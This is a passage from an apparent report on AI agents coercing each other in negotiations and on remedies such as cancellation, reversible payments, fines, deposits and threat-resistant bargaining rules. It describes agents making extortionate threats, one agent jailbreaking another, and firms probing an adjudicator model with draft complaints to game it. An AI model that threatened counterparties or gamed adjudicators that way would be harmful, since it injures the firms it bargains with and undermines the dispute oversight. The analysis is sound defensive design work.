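The agent that accepted the price is a poor choice to make this decision because the supplier may still be threatening it, perhaps with a report accusing it of misconduct. Stone's draft lets an agent flag a problem but requires its principal to file the dispute. The principal can also appoint a delegate in advance. A second agent could act quickly as the delegate, as long as the supplier can't contact it or find out which firm's system it runs on.

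The retailer's managers may also still be under pressure. Until the retailer has another source of stock, an adjudicator should ignore any confirmation it gives and keep the disputed money in escrow.

The victim shouldn't be able to keep an agreement that harms outsiders, such as price-fixing between vending-machine agents, even if it now prefers the higher profits.

### Reversing a payment

If the supplier has already received the money, somebody has to take it back. A bank can sometimes do this, but transfers on a blockchain are normally final. Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, designed and prototyped reversible versions of Ethereum's two most widely used token standards, one for interchangeable tokens such as digital dollars and the other for unique items. They had theft in mind, but the retailer could use the same steps:

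1. The retailer asks for a freeze, identifies the payment, links to its evidence and puts up a stake.
2. A program picks judges at random from a large pool, perhaps 12 of them. They take a day or two to decide on the freeze, and their votes stay secret until enough of them have voted.
3. If they approve, the token's own program finds the money and locks it, even if the supplier has passed it on.
4. Both sides present evidence at a trial, which may last weeks or months.
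5. The judges either send the locked tokens back to the retailer or unlock them where they are.

The third step is the most difficult. At each account, the program locks

min(amount still to be found, available balance)

and looks for the rest in the accounts to which the owner later sent money, starting with the most recent transfer. It ignores transfers that the owner made before the disputed money arrived.

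Suppose the retailer pays the $400 increase separately and the supplier already has $100 in its account. The supplier then pays $150 to a packaging firm and then $250 to a haulier, which leaves it with $100. The program locks this $100 and needs to lock another $300. It locks $250 at the haulier, which was paid most recently, and the last $50 at the packaging firm. The program makes all three locks in a single transaction, so nobody can move the money partway through.

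The haulier and the packaging firm did honest work for that money. Wang and colleagues would take a stolen item from its current owner even if the owner bought it honestly. They say this is consistent with tort law in many countries, but that other policies are possible. Duress needs a different policy, because people who give value without knowing about a threat can normally keep what they receive. So the program should lock only the supplier's $100, and the retailer should recover the other $300 from the supplier in another way.

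The retailer would also have to file within four days of each payment, the window Wang and colleagues suggest, because the token's program cannot freeze an older transfer, whatever the judges decide. A transfer frozen within the window can stay frozen after it closes, so the retailer could then wait months for the ruling.

A longer reversal window would make the tokens less useful. Anyone who accepts reversible tokens in exchange for an irreversible currency will want to wait until the window closes, because otherwise they could hand over the currency and then lose the tokens. Two reversible tokens can be exchanged immediately, since reversing one transfer would justify reversing the other. Wang and colleagues therefore expect that if a few important tokens became reversible, others would follow.

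### Undoing other actions

AI agents also place orders, change records and send files. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls for "rollbacks", which are tools that void or undo an agent's actions, and for a way to request them. In one example, two users let their agents trade on condition that the transaction is reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). The same condition could be extended to cover threats. This example seems to be the closest published proposal to cancelling a coerced agreement.

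The paper also gives reasons firms might resist. A merchant can't predict demand well if customers' agents keep undoing orders, and users may supervise their agents less if someone else pays for the mistakes. The paper suggests limiting rollbacks to users who pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

Few systems can suspend, cancel or reverse an agreement yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of these only correct an agent's own memory, and the survey reports that undoing an external effect, such as a payment, is even rarer.

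One approach is to pair each action with another that compensates for it, such as an order with a cancellation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into those that an agent can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each use of a tool and runs the paired action if something goes wrong. If it can't find one, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. This assumption would be dangerous if, for example, the tool had emailed the retailer's customer list to the supplier.

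*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier situation exactly. Somebody must have a full record of it, whoever restores it must need no one else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A coerced payment usually fails the second condition, because the retailer can't take money out of the supplier's account. It also fails the third once the supplier has spent the money.

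Restoring an old copy can cause new harm too. In small tests with text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved version erased edits others had made since. A procedure that merged the versions kept later edits to other paragraphs but left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve. If the retailer's staff have changed the delivery address since the threat, an adjudicator should restore the old price without replacing the whole contract file.

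### The $1.40 price after two months

Suppose the retailer pays $1.40 per unit for two months before the adjudicator rules that the supplier's threat produced the agreement. The retailer chooses to cancel the increase. It bought 2,000 units in that time and paid $0.40 too much for each, so the supplier owes it $800.

| Two months of trade | Retailer pays | Retailer earns | Supplier earns |
|---|---|---|---|
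| At $1.40, before the ruling | $2,800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| After the supplier returns $800 | $2,000 | $1,200 | $400 |

The second row shows what both firms would have earned if the supplier had kept its promise. The $1.00 price also applies again for the remaining four months, which is worth another $1,600 to the retailer.

A finance company that knew nothing about the threat might have bought the right to collect the retailer's next four payments after the price rose. Those payments would total $5,600 at $1.40, but only $4,000 at $1.00. A buyer of debt normally gets no better claim than the seller had, so the finance company could collect only $4,000 from the retailer and would have to recover its loss from the supplier. If the supplier is insolvent, the finance company bears that loss. A public register that showed which prices could still be challenged would let finance companies wait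 or pay less for debts based on those prices.

Suppose the supplier also demanded the retailer's sales forecasts as part of the new agreement. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a disclosure as impossible to undo, even if the sender can delete the message. The adjudicator could order the supplier to delete the forecasts and stop using them, but it couldn't easily check for copies, and the supplier's staff might remember the figures. It could award the retailer the price it would have charged for the forecasts in a free negotiation, but that price is hard to estimate. So it would have been much better to keep the forecasts in escrow, unread, until the challenge period ended.

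### If the supplier carries out its threat after the ruling

The supplier may still respond to the ruling by stopping deliveries. If it does, the retailer loses $600 a month, or $2,400 over the rest of the contract. The retailer can claim this loss as damages for breach, but the money may arrive after the shop has closed down.

Money that the marketplace already holds would arrive sooner. Mohammadkhani and colleagues let an operator hold back a fraction of each payment as a reserve and delay the rest. They intend the money for refunds, but it could also cover losses from retaliation. A 10% reserve on two payments of $1,400 would be only $280, or about two weeks of the retailer's lost profit. Delaying each payment by a month would keep $1,400 available, enough for about ten weeks, but every honest supplier would also wait a month for its money.

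The retailer can protect itself better by choosing when to complain. Each month at $1.40 costs it an extra $400, which it can recover later, while each month without deliveries costs it $600. It could send a duress signal, keep paying, look for another supplier and file its complaint once it has found one. This works only if the challenge period stays open until then.

The precautions depend on the threat. If the supplier threatened to flood the retailer's ordering system with false orders, the company that hosts the system should revoke the supplier's access before anybody announces the ruling. If the supplier threatened to publish a trade secret, no reserve or password change could undo the publication, and the retailer might reasonably decide to keep paying $1.40.

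## How cancellation changes the incentives to threaten and to complain

An adjudicator's rulings also affect deals that it never sees. Suppliers will make fewer threats if they expect to lose the extra money they gain from them, and retailers will file more complaints if they expect to get out of deals easily.

### The expected profit from a threat

Suppose the supplier's agent demands $1.40 and the retailer's agent accepts, so the supplier gains $400 a month. Let *d* be the probability that the adjudicator discovers the threat, takes the $400 back and fines the supplier an amount *F*. The supplier's expected gain is

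(1 − *d*) × $400 − *d* × *F*

Without a fine, the threat is profitable unless detection is certain. A supplier that gains $400 a month from a successful threat still makes $200 a month on average if it loses half its cases, because cancellation only takes away the gain. To make the threat unprofitable, the fine must exceed $400 × (1 − *d*) / *d*, where *d* is the probability that the threat is detected and cancelled.

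| Probability of detection and reversal | Expected gain without a fine | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $360 | More than $3,600 |
| 50% | $200 | More than $400 |
| 80% | $80 | More than $100 |

This is the usual economic argument for punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award them only if a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The total payment should then equal the harm divided by the probability of liability. If that probability is 50%, the supplier should pay $800 in total, which is the $400 it returns plus a $400 fine.

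The probability *d* covers every step from noticing the threat to recovering the money. The supplier can reduce it by also threatening to stop deliveries if the retailer complains. If that lowered *d* from 80% to 40%, the fine needed would rise from $100 to $600. A marketplace should therefore punish threats against complaining more heavily than the original demand.

A flat fine can also encourage worse threats. If the supplier risks the same $400 whether it threatens to stop deliveries or to sabotage the retailer's ordering system, it may as well choose whichever threat frightens the retailer more. The fine should increase with the harm threatened as well as with the money gained.

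### Threats that fail

The calculation so far assumes that the retailer's agent gives in. Let *q* be the probability that it does. If it refuses and the supplier stops deliveries, the supplier has to sell to its other buyer at $0.95 and loses $50 a month. The expected gain becomes

*q* × [(1 − *d*) × $400 − *d* × *F*] − (1 − *q*) × $50

The table takes *q* from the rates at which targets gave up the favourite slot in the scheduling experiment by Smith and colleagues, and assumes a 50% probability of detection. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often these models would give in over a price. Stubbornness may also explain the experiment's results as well as threats do.

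| Target | Gives in | Expected gain without a fine | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | −$17.50 | None |
| Average of three targets | 53.5% | $83.75 | More than $313 |
| Gemma 4 | 79% | $147.50 | More than $373 |

Cancellation alone is enough to deter threats against an agent that rarely gives in, so an adjudicator and a stubborn agent reinforce each other. But this holds only if the supplier carries out its threat when the agent refuses. If the supplier can back down and continue at $1.00, a failed threat costs it nothing, and threatening even the most stubborn target is worth $26 on average.

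The marketplace could also fine suppliers for threats that are refused. If it detected half of those too, the fine needed to deter threats against the average target would fall from $313 to about $168. The law of duress can't punish refused threats by itself, because they leave no agreement to cancel. One reason to punish them, which Elhauge gives, is that a failed threat still causes conflict and wastes time, and the threatener may carry it out.

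Deterrence weakens both when the adjudicator misses guilty suppliers and when it fines honest ones. If an honest supplier also has a 5% chance of paying the fine, honesty becomes less attractive, and at 50% detection the fine must rise from $400 to about $444 to deter as well as before. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports an experiment in which people could steal from other participants under different rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. Both kinds of mistake made theft more common, and wrongful convictions had the stronger effect. AI agents may weigh the two differently.

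### When cancellation hurts the victim

Suppose the contract at $1.00 is still in force, another buyer offers $1.30, and the retailer cannot collect damages if the supplier breaks its promise. The supplier can earn $500 a month by leaving. If the retailer can bind itself to pay $1.40, the supplier stays and the retailer keeps $200. If the adjudicator is certain to cancel the increase, the supplier has no reason to stay, and the retailer gets nothing.

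Because of this problem, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) argue in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* that courts should enforce a changed contract whenever the threat behind the change was credible, however coercive it was. Under duress law, courts ask whether the victim had a reasonable alternative. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar consider this question useless in such cases, because a victim with a good alternative would not have given in. They propose that courts examine the threatener's alternatives instead.

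In their model, a threat to break a contract is credible if keeping the contract would cost the seller more than the damages it expects to pay. Here, keeping the contract costs the supplier $300 a month, while the retailer's loss would be $600, so the threat is credible only if the supplier expects to pay less than half of that loss. The supplier might expect this because it has few assets, a judgment would take years, or the retailer would accept a low settlement.

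Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar are more sceptical of a seller that has found a better buyer than of one whose costs have risen, because the better price gives the seller money to pay damages. The supplier in this example must therefore be out of legal reach, not just poor, perhaps because all its accounts are in a country where the retailer can't enforce a judgment.

In Kelsey-Hayes v Galtaco (1990), Galtaco was a loss-making foundry that supplied Kelsey-Hayes with castings for car brakes. It obtained two price increases of 30% by threatening to close. Kelsey-Hayes agreed because a shortage might have stopped a production line at Ford, but later refused to pay the extra. The court sided with Kelsey-Hayes and considered only Kelsey-Hayes's lack of alternatives. Yet Galtaco's board had already decided to close the business, and did so once the contract ended. If Galtaco had foreseen the ruling, it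 would probably have closed sooner, which Kelsey-Hayes had agreed to pay more to prevent.

The proposal does not protect bluffers. If the supplier's only other buyer offers $0.95, the supplier's threat to leave is not credible, and an adjudicator that can verify this should cancel the price increase. The retailer's agent doesn't need to know the supplier's alternatives, because it can agree to the higher price, receive the goods and let the adjudicator determine whether the threat was credible.

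### Leverage that somebody created

The supplier may have created its position in order to make the threat, a possibility the objection overlooks. *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention* (Shavell, 2007) gives the hypothetical example of a builder who uses an unnecessarily expensive method that no other firm knows, then threatens to leave halfway through the job unless the customer pays far more. Enforcing the new price would give builders a reason to choose such methods. If courts always cancelled it, builders would have no reason to use a method that is only useful as leverage, so the customer would never face the threat.

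Customers also waste money protecting themselves. If the retailer expects a 30% chance each month of having to pay an extra $400, it would spend up to $120 a month on a backup supplier that it may never use. It might also invest less in its shop, because the supplier can demand more from a more profitable shop.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar dispute that last point. If the supplier really would leave, refusing to enforce the price increase doesn't protect the retailer's investment, because the retailer then loses all the profit from that investment instead of part of it. They are right about a supplier that would leave anyway, but their argument fails if the supplier would never have considered leaving without the chance to extort a higher price.

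Elhauge shows how a threat can become credible merely because somebody makes it. In the earlier example of the supplier whose other buyer pays only $0.95, a month without deliveries costs the supplier $50. A single day costs it only about $1.67, while the retailer loses $20. The supplier can therefore stop deliveries one day at a time until the retailer gives in. Each day is worth the cost if the supplier expects the retailer to end up paying an extra $400 a month. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that such a threat is credible, so the new price would be enforceable under their test. Elhauge would not enforce it, because the supplier would have had no reason to stop for even a day if threats had been impossible.

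The supplier may carry out a threat at a loss so that other retailers take its next demand seriously. That reputation is worth having only if adjudicators enforce the deals it produces. Whether the threat is credible therefore depends on the adjudicator's rule, so the adjudicator can't use credibility to choose that rule.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar recognise that a seller might inflate its costs or take on debt to make a threat credible, and would let courts that detect this refuse to enforce the deal. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, generalise this exception, arguing that a deal should be voidable if the threatener's commitment came from an investment whose only purpose was to transfer wealth.

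This matters for AI agents because a firm can easily make itself hard to sue. It could run its agent through a company that owns nothing and move each payment out of that company as soon as it arrives. If an adjudicator enforced the $1.40 price because the retailer couldn't collect damages, every supplier would have a reason to make itself hard to sue.

Cancelling every increase also causes losses, and their size depends on how many suppliers have a real alternative. Suppose 100 suppliers would demand $1.40 if adjudicators enforced it, and none of them can be made to pay damages. Those with a real buyer at $1.30 would leave if adjudicators always cancelled, which costs each of their retailers $200 a month. The others would continue at $1.00, which saves each of their retailers $400 a month. Retailers as a group therefore benefit from cancellation unless more than two thirds of the suppliers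 have a real alternative. The firms' combined profits still fall by $300 a month for each supplier that leaves, because the new buyer values the goods less than the retailer does.

In *Credible Coercion*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004) concede that relief can help if the threat was not credible or if the law can deter people from making threats. An adjudicator that handles thousands of similar negotiations, under rules that every agent can read in advance, can better deter threats than a court that sees one dispute years later.

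### Limiting the price

The adjudicator can also cancel the deal instead of enforcing $1.40 or restoring $1.00. Shavell argues that courts should cancel a deal whatever the price if the threatener created the leverage. If the leverage came from events, they should cancel the deal only if the price is excessive, so that sellers learn to ask for less.

American courts have long done something like this. In Goebel v Linn (1882), a mild winter ruined the ice crop, and a brewery agreed to pay $3.50 for ice instead of the contract price of $2.00. The court enforced the new price. In Magnolia Petroleum v National Oil Transport (1923), a towboat operator found a helpless barge and obtained a promise of $15,000 for about a day's towing, which normally cost $500 to $600 a day. The court reduced the payment to $1,700, which left the operator a good reason to help the next barge but less reason to demand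 an excessive price.

The same approach would help the retailer whose supplier has a real buyer at $1.30. Suppose the adjudicator lets the supplier charge up to $1.32.

| Rule | What the supplier does | Supplier earns | Retailer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce $1.40 | Stays | $600 | $200 |
| Cancel every increase | Leaves | $500 | $0 |
| Allow up to $1.32 | Stays | $520 | $280 |

Shavell agrees with Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar that enforcing price increases is better than cancelling all of them, but argues that a court that can limit the price can help the victim without driving the seller away. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also consider a limit, but worry mainly that courts would set it wrongly. Elhauge defines a fair price as the lowest that would persuade the seller to perform. The three proposals therefore differ much less once the adjudicator can verify the outside offer, which the supplier's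 agent could have lodged with the mediator before bargaining.

The limit should be generous, because setting it too low costs the retailer more than setting it too high. A limit of $1.37 would cost the retailer $50 a month more than a limit of $1.32, but the retailer loses $280 if the lower limit makes the supplier leave. The higher limit is therefore better for the retailer if the supplier has more than about an 18% chance of leaving under the lower limit and would stay under the higher one.

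The supplier will also charge for the adjudicator's mistakes. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar calculate that if courts wrongly cancel a justified increase 20% of the time, sellers need an increase 25% larger to make up for it. Here the supplier would need an increase of 37.5 cents instead of 30, which is slightly more than even the $1.37 limit allows.

A supplier that made itself impossible to sue should not benefit from any of this. The adjudicator should restore $1.00 in its case and accept that some retailers will lose their supplier. A limit can reduce the profit from created leverage but not eliminate it, so firms would still have a reason to create leverage.

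### Complaints by a party that regrets the deal

Now suppose the contract had expired and the supplier got a price of $1.40 through hard bargaining. The retailer regrets the price and falsely claims it was coerced. If the adjudicator believes the claim, the retailer saves $400 a month.

If 5% of false complaints succeed and complaining is free, each one is worth $20 on average, so a retailer whose agent can file complaints automatically has an incentive to dispute every deal it dislikes. Similarly, in one version of Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's model, every buyer accepts the higher price and then goes to court to cancel it, including those who are sure to lose.

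A deposit that the retailer forfeits if its complaint fails would discourage this. The deposit *D* must satisfy

0.05 × $400 < 0.95 × *D*

so it must exceed about $21. For a deal with six months left to run, the retailer could save $2,400, and the deposit would have to exceed about $126.

A $21 deposit would barely reduce a genuine victim's incentive to complain. A victim with an 80% chance of winning back $400 would still gain about $316 on average by complaining, after allowing for the risk of losing the deposit. The deposit deters only complainants who think their chance of success is below about 5%.

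However, complainants can choose which deals to dispute. A retailer would pick the negotiations in which the supplier's agent wrote something clumsy that looks like a threat. If the retailer knows which language model the adjudicator uses, it could test a draft complaint on that model hundreds of times before filing. If the false complaints it selected succeeded 30% of the time, the deposit would have to exceed $171. The marketplace should therefore set deposits according to the success rate of the false complaints that firms file, which may be much higher than the adjudicator's average error rate.

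Who receives the fine also matters. If the supplier pays a $400 fine to the retailer, a successful false complaint is worth $800, and the deposit needed at a 5% error rate doubles to about $42. Paying fines into a common fund avoids this. A small reward for the complainant may still be worthwhile, because a real victim that complains risks losing its supplier and otherwise only gets its own money back.

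### Threatening to complain

The retailer might only need to threaten its false complaint. It could tell the supplier's agent to cut the price to $0.90 or face an accusation of coercion. If the adjudicator wrongly believes such accusations 5% of the time, a complaint costs the supplier, on average, 5% of the disputed $400 plus 5% of the fine. That is $40 with a $400 fine, but $200 with the $3,600 fine needed when only 10% of coercion is detected. An honest supplier might pay to avoid either loss. Heavy fines are a poor substitute for good detection because they give dishonest complainants more leverage.

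A complaint can bring in a settlement even when it would cost more to pursue than it is expected to win. Elhauge mentions that Lucian Bebchuk showed this for lawsuits. Suppose a dispute has three stages and each side spends $10 per stage. The retailer's false complaint is worth $20 on average but costs $30 to pursue from start to finish. Before the last stage, only $10 of that cost remains, so the retailer would continue. It would expect to gain $10 from the last stage, and the supplier would expect to lose $30, so they might settle for $20, halfway between the two figures. Expecting that settlement, the retailer would also pay for the second stage, and for the same reason the first, so the supplier might as well pay the $20 at the beginning.

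The $21 deposit removes this leverage. It reduces the average value of the complaint to almost nothing, so the retailer would not spend $10 on the last stage, and the supplier has no reason to settle earlier. But this works only if the retailer gets its deposit back when it withdraws. If withdrawing forfeited the deposit, continuing would cost $10 and give the retailer a 5% chance of winning $400 and recovering the $21, which is worth about $21 on average. A rule meant to punish withdrawal would therefore make the retailer's threat credible again. A small filing fee could discourage firms from filing and withdrawing complaints just to freeze a payment.

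A coerced retailer must still be able to say that it will complain, so a ban on trading silence for better terms should allow offers to settle the disputed price. The adjudicator could also review settlements, since a supplier that extorted $1.40 might also force the retailer to withdraw its complaint.

### Victims and threateners without money

A deposit of $126 may be too much for a small shop that earned only $200 last month. The adjudicator could waive it when a detector has independently flagged the negotiation, because such a complaint is more likely to be true. Or it could collect the deposit only after the complaint fails, in instalments if necessary. An insurer could pay deposits for its customers, which would give it a reason to check their complaints first.

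Taking away a losing complainant's right to complain again would be a bad alternative, even though it would cost a poor firm nothing immediately. Once a supplier learned that a retailer had lost this right, it could threaten the retailer without risk.

Fines have the opposite problem. An AI agent normally has no money of its own, so the fine has to fall on its principal, and the principal may be a company with an empty account. If the most that the adjudicator can collect as a fine is *A*, a threat is unprofitable only when

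*d* > $400 / ($400 + *A*)

With $400 available, the adjudicator must catch more than half of all threats. With $100, it must catch more than 80%. With nothing available, even perfect detection would only remove the profit from threatening. This assumes the supplier can still return the original $400. If it has moved that money too, cancellation may recover nothing.

A defendant with limited assets may also pay too little on average even when the court's awards are right on average. In an example by Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, the correct damages are $1,000, but the court awards $500 half the time and $1,500 the other half. A defendant with only $1,100 pays $500 or $1,100, for an average of $800. A marketplace that imposes occasional large fines would similarly collect less than its rules specify from agents that can't pay in full.

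The most direct solution is to require a bond before an agent may negotiate. A $400 bond would cost an honest supplier about $3.30 a month at 10% annual interest, and the marketplace could return it once nobody can challenge the supplier's deals. The bond would have to grow with the value of those deals, because otherwise a supplier could threaten ten retailers at once and risk only $400.

Suspension from the marketplace can replace part of the fine. If the supplier earns $200 a month from the retailer and would earn $150 elsewhere, each month of suspension costs it $50, so eight months cost it about as much as a $400 fine. But the retailer would also lose its only supplier, which would cost it $600 a month, so the ban should cover new customers first. Suspension also works only if the marketplace knows who owns each agent, because otherwise the supplier could register a new agent the same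 afternoon and lose almost nothing.

Even a well-funded supplier may not respond to these penalties if its agent learned to make threats in training. For the penalties to work, either the agent must know the rules and take its principal's losses into account, or the principal must notice the fines and change the agent's instructions. When agents complete thousands of deals a day, an agent may repeat the same threat many times before a fine arrives a month later. The marketplace could act sooner by suspending an agent's authority to raise prices after the first confirmed threat, until its principal has changed the instructions or replaced the model.

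## Bargaining rules and agent policies that make threats less profitable

Cancellation and fines take effect only after someone makes a threat. A marketplace can also adopt bargaining rules that make threats less useful, and a principal can give its agent a policy that makes the agent a less attractive target. Designing either requires understanding why the power to cause harm is worth money even in a negotiation that ends peacefully.

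### Nash's model of bargaining with threats

The mathematician John Nash modelled this problem in 1953. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) restates his game, two players first choose their threats. Once each knows the other's threat, both name the payoff they want. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it asked for; otherwise, both carry out their threats.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives a formula for Nash's solution when two players can pay each other. Let *s* be the most the players can earn together, and let *d* be the lead player 1 can secure over player 2 when each tries only to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. Player 1 then receives (*s* + *d*) / 2 and player 2 receives (*s* − *d*) / 2.

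Suppose the supplier's contract with the retailer has expired. Together they can earn $800 a month by trading. If they don't trade, the supplier earns $150 from its other buyer and the retailer earns nothing, so *d* is $150. Trading therefore earns them $650 more than not trading, and they share this gain equally. The supplier gets $475 and the retailer $325, which corresponds to a price of $1.275 a unit.

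Now suppose the supplier can also flood the retailer's ordering system with false orders, which would cost the retailer $200 a month and the supplier $50. If the talks fail, the supplier will end up with $100 and the retailer with −$200, so *d* rises to $300. The supplier now gets $550 and the retailer $250, at a price of $1.35. The supplier earns an extra $75 a month from being able to send false orders, without ever sending one.

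In general, a party that can inflict harm *h* at a cost *c* to itself gains (*h* − *c*) / 2 at the target's expense, so a threat is worth nothing unless carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. If a marketplace charged the supplier $150 for each month of sabotage, the sabotage would cost the supplier as much as the retailer, and threatening it would gain the supplier nothing. The marketplace would have to prove that the sabotage happened, but not that anyone had threatened it.

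The retailer can make threats too. If it could post hostile reviews that cost the supplier $120 a month and itself $20, *d* would fall from $300 to $200 and the split would move to $500 and $300. Both firms therefore have a reason to spend money on the means to harm each other, even if they never expect to use them.

Leverage can also be hard to spot. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's games, two players can earn 3 together, each can guarantee itself 0, and the possible results look symmetrical. But one player has a move that puts it 1 ahead of the other, whatever the other does, so Nash's solution splits the 3 into 2 for that player and 1 for the other.

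According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Nash proved that his game has exactly one such disagreement point, so the game gives a definite prediction. But the prediction assumes that players carry out their threats even at a loss. The supplier would lose $50 by sending the false orders, so its threat is not credible unless it commits in advance to carrying it out. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that this problem is much less serious when two players deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, as most suppliers and retailers do.

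### The leverage of a gatekeeper

Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's solution to larger groups, and their results matter for marketplace design. In one example, the output of a very large number of people depends on a regulator's approval. The regulator produces nothing, but its power to refuse is worth 25% of the total output. If two regulators must both approve, their combined power is worth 42%. If approval from either one is enough, it is worth 8.5%.

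A program that must approve every sale in a marketplace would have similar leverage over the traders. These figures suggest that the marketplace should let traders choose between two approvers instead of requiring both.

Punishment also reduces the value of the regulator's position more than proportionally. If the regulator expects a punishment equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output for refusing without good reason, that value falls to (1 − *c*)² of what it was. A punishment worth half the lost output therefore reduces the regulator's 25% to about 6%.

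### Fixing the disagreement point

A mediator could restore the split of $475 and $325 by using no trade as the disagreement point. It would collect the two firms' costs and outside offers, calculate the price of $1.275, and ignore anything either firm could do to the other. If a contract at $1.00 were still in force, the mediator would instead use continued trade at that price as the disagreement point.

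If the supplier invented a buyer offering $1.30, its award would rise from $475 to $650, so the mediator should count only outside offers that come with proof.

*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) replaces the fixed disagreement point with a fair draw. If the players can't agree, the draw picks one of them to choose almost any bargain available. Suppose the supplier and the retailer may choose only prices that leave neither worse off than no trade. The supplier would choose $1.60 and earn $800, while the retailer would choose $0.95 and earn $650. Before the draw, failure to agree is worth an average of $475 to the supplier and $325 to the retailer, the same split again. Neither can improve its position by making failure worse, as long as the mechanism can enforce the winner's price on the loser of the draw.

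However, a calculation does not stop sabotage. The supplier could reject $1.275, demand $1.35 and threaten to sabotage the ordering system, and the retailer would still lose $200 if it refused. The mediator has to make sure that failed talks lead to nothing worse than no trade. For instance, the company that hosts the ordering system could cut off the supplier's access before the talks start.

### Mediators that act for the parties

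Some mediators can act on a party's behalf. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the standard model, which *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out formally. Each agent either sends the mediator a message authorising it to act or acts for itself. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for every possible group of agents that sign up. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) uses a version in which the mediator can also respond to the actions of agents that have not signed up, although it can never control them.

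The mediator can use these announcements to give everybody a reason to sign up. In the example, it could promise the following:

- If both firms sign up, they trade at $1.275.
- If only the retailer signs up, the mediator refuses any price above $1.275 on its behalf.
- If only the supplier signs up, the mediator refuses any price below $1.275 on its behalf.

Neither firm can then get a better price by staying out while the other is in. When each agent does best by signing up as long as all the others do, the result is a mediated equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff always exists in symmetric games, where the players have interchangeable roles. A supplier and a retailer have different roles, so the proof doesn't cover them and each mediator for them has to be checked separately.

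Threats from groups are harder to resist. Several suppliers might leave together and threaten the same retailer, and to prevent this, a mediator has to consider every possible group. There are 1,023 possible groups among 10 agents and more than a billion among 30.

The protection also depends on the retailer being unable to take back its authority. In the model, each agent decides once whether to sign up. In practice, a retailer that can withdraw at any time may do so as soon as the supplier threatens it, and the supplier will know this.

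### Two rules for dividing the gains

Adam and Ehud Kalai proposed the coco value, which splits a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explains the calculation. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs and choose the actions that maximize this average. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The coco value is the sum of the two results, and the players reach it by taking the best joint action and then making a side payment.

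With sabotage available, the cooperative part gives each firm $400 and the competitive part moves $150 from the retailer to the supplier. The supplier again gets $550 and the retailer $250, because the coco value equals Nash's solution for two players who can pay each other.

The Kalais argue that this division is fair. It reflects each side's real position, so neither would gain by fighting. But if a marketplace adopted it as a rule, the supplier would gain $75 a month from learning how to attack the retailer's system, and would pay almost that much to learn. The coco value may predict how unregulated agents will bargain, but it is a poor rule to impose on them because it rewards agents for becoming able to attack each other.

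Diffractor's LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses this defect. The competitive part assumes that each side cares as much about reducing the other's payoff as about raising its own. Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, in which each player pursues only its own payoff.

The rule imagines a coin toss to decide who moves first. The first mover picks an action, knowing that the other will respond in its own interest. It can then pay the other just enough to choose the response that is best for both of them together, and keep the rest. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the most that each player could keep by moving first. Player 1's ROSE value is

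(*s* + *e*₁ − *e*₂) / 2

Suppose the supplier can deliver, sell elsewhere or send false orders, while the retailer can only pay. The supplier could keep $150 and the retailer $650, so the supplier's ROSE value is $150. The option to send false orders doesn't change this value, because using it would leave the supplier with only $100, less than it would earn by selling elsewhere. This would be true even if the false orders cost the retailer $10,000.

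| Rule | Supplier and retailer earn, without sabotage | With sabotage available |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution or the coco value | $475 and $325 | $550 and $250 |
| Disagreement point fixed at no trade | $475 and $325 | $475 and $325 |
| ROSE value, if the retailer can only pay | $150 and $650 | $150 and $650 |

The rule in the last row resists the threat but gives the supplier no more than its other buyer would pay. Suppliers would be unlikely to accept that. If the agents must instead agree on a price before anything happens, the ROSE rule picks the midpoint between the best prices that each could demand without making the other prefer that the talks fail. Without sabotage, those prices are $1.60 and $0.95, and the midpoint is $1.275. But if failure means sabotage, the retailer would pay up to $1.80 and the supplier would accept as little as $0.90. The midpoint is then $1.35, the same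 as in Nash's solution, so the rule no longer protects the retailer from the threat.

Diffractor also acknowledges that the ROSE value only partly resists threats. The proof covers harm that a player can add to any outcome, whatever the other player does. It doesn't cover a program that sends false orders only if the retailer refuses to pay. The threatener can still gain from such conditional threats, though the gain depends more on what it can get than on how much it can hurt the target. Since almost every threat in a negotiation is conditional, a marketplace would be better protected by fixing the disagreement point and blocking sabotage than by adopting the ROSE value.

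### When a party stays outside

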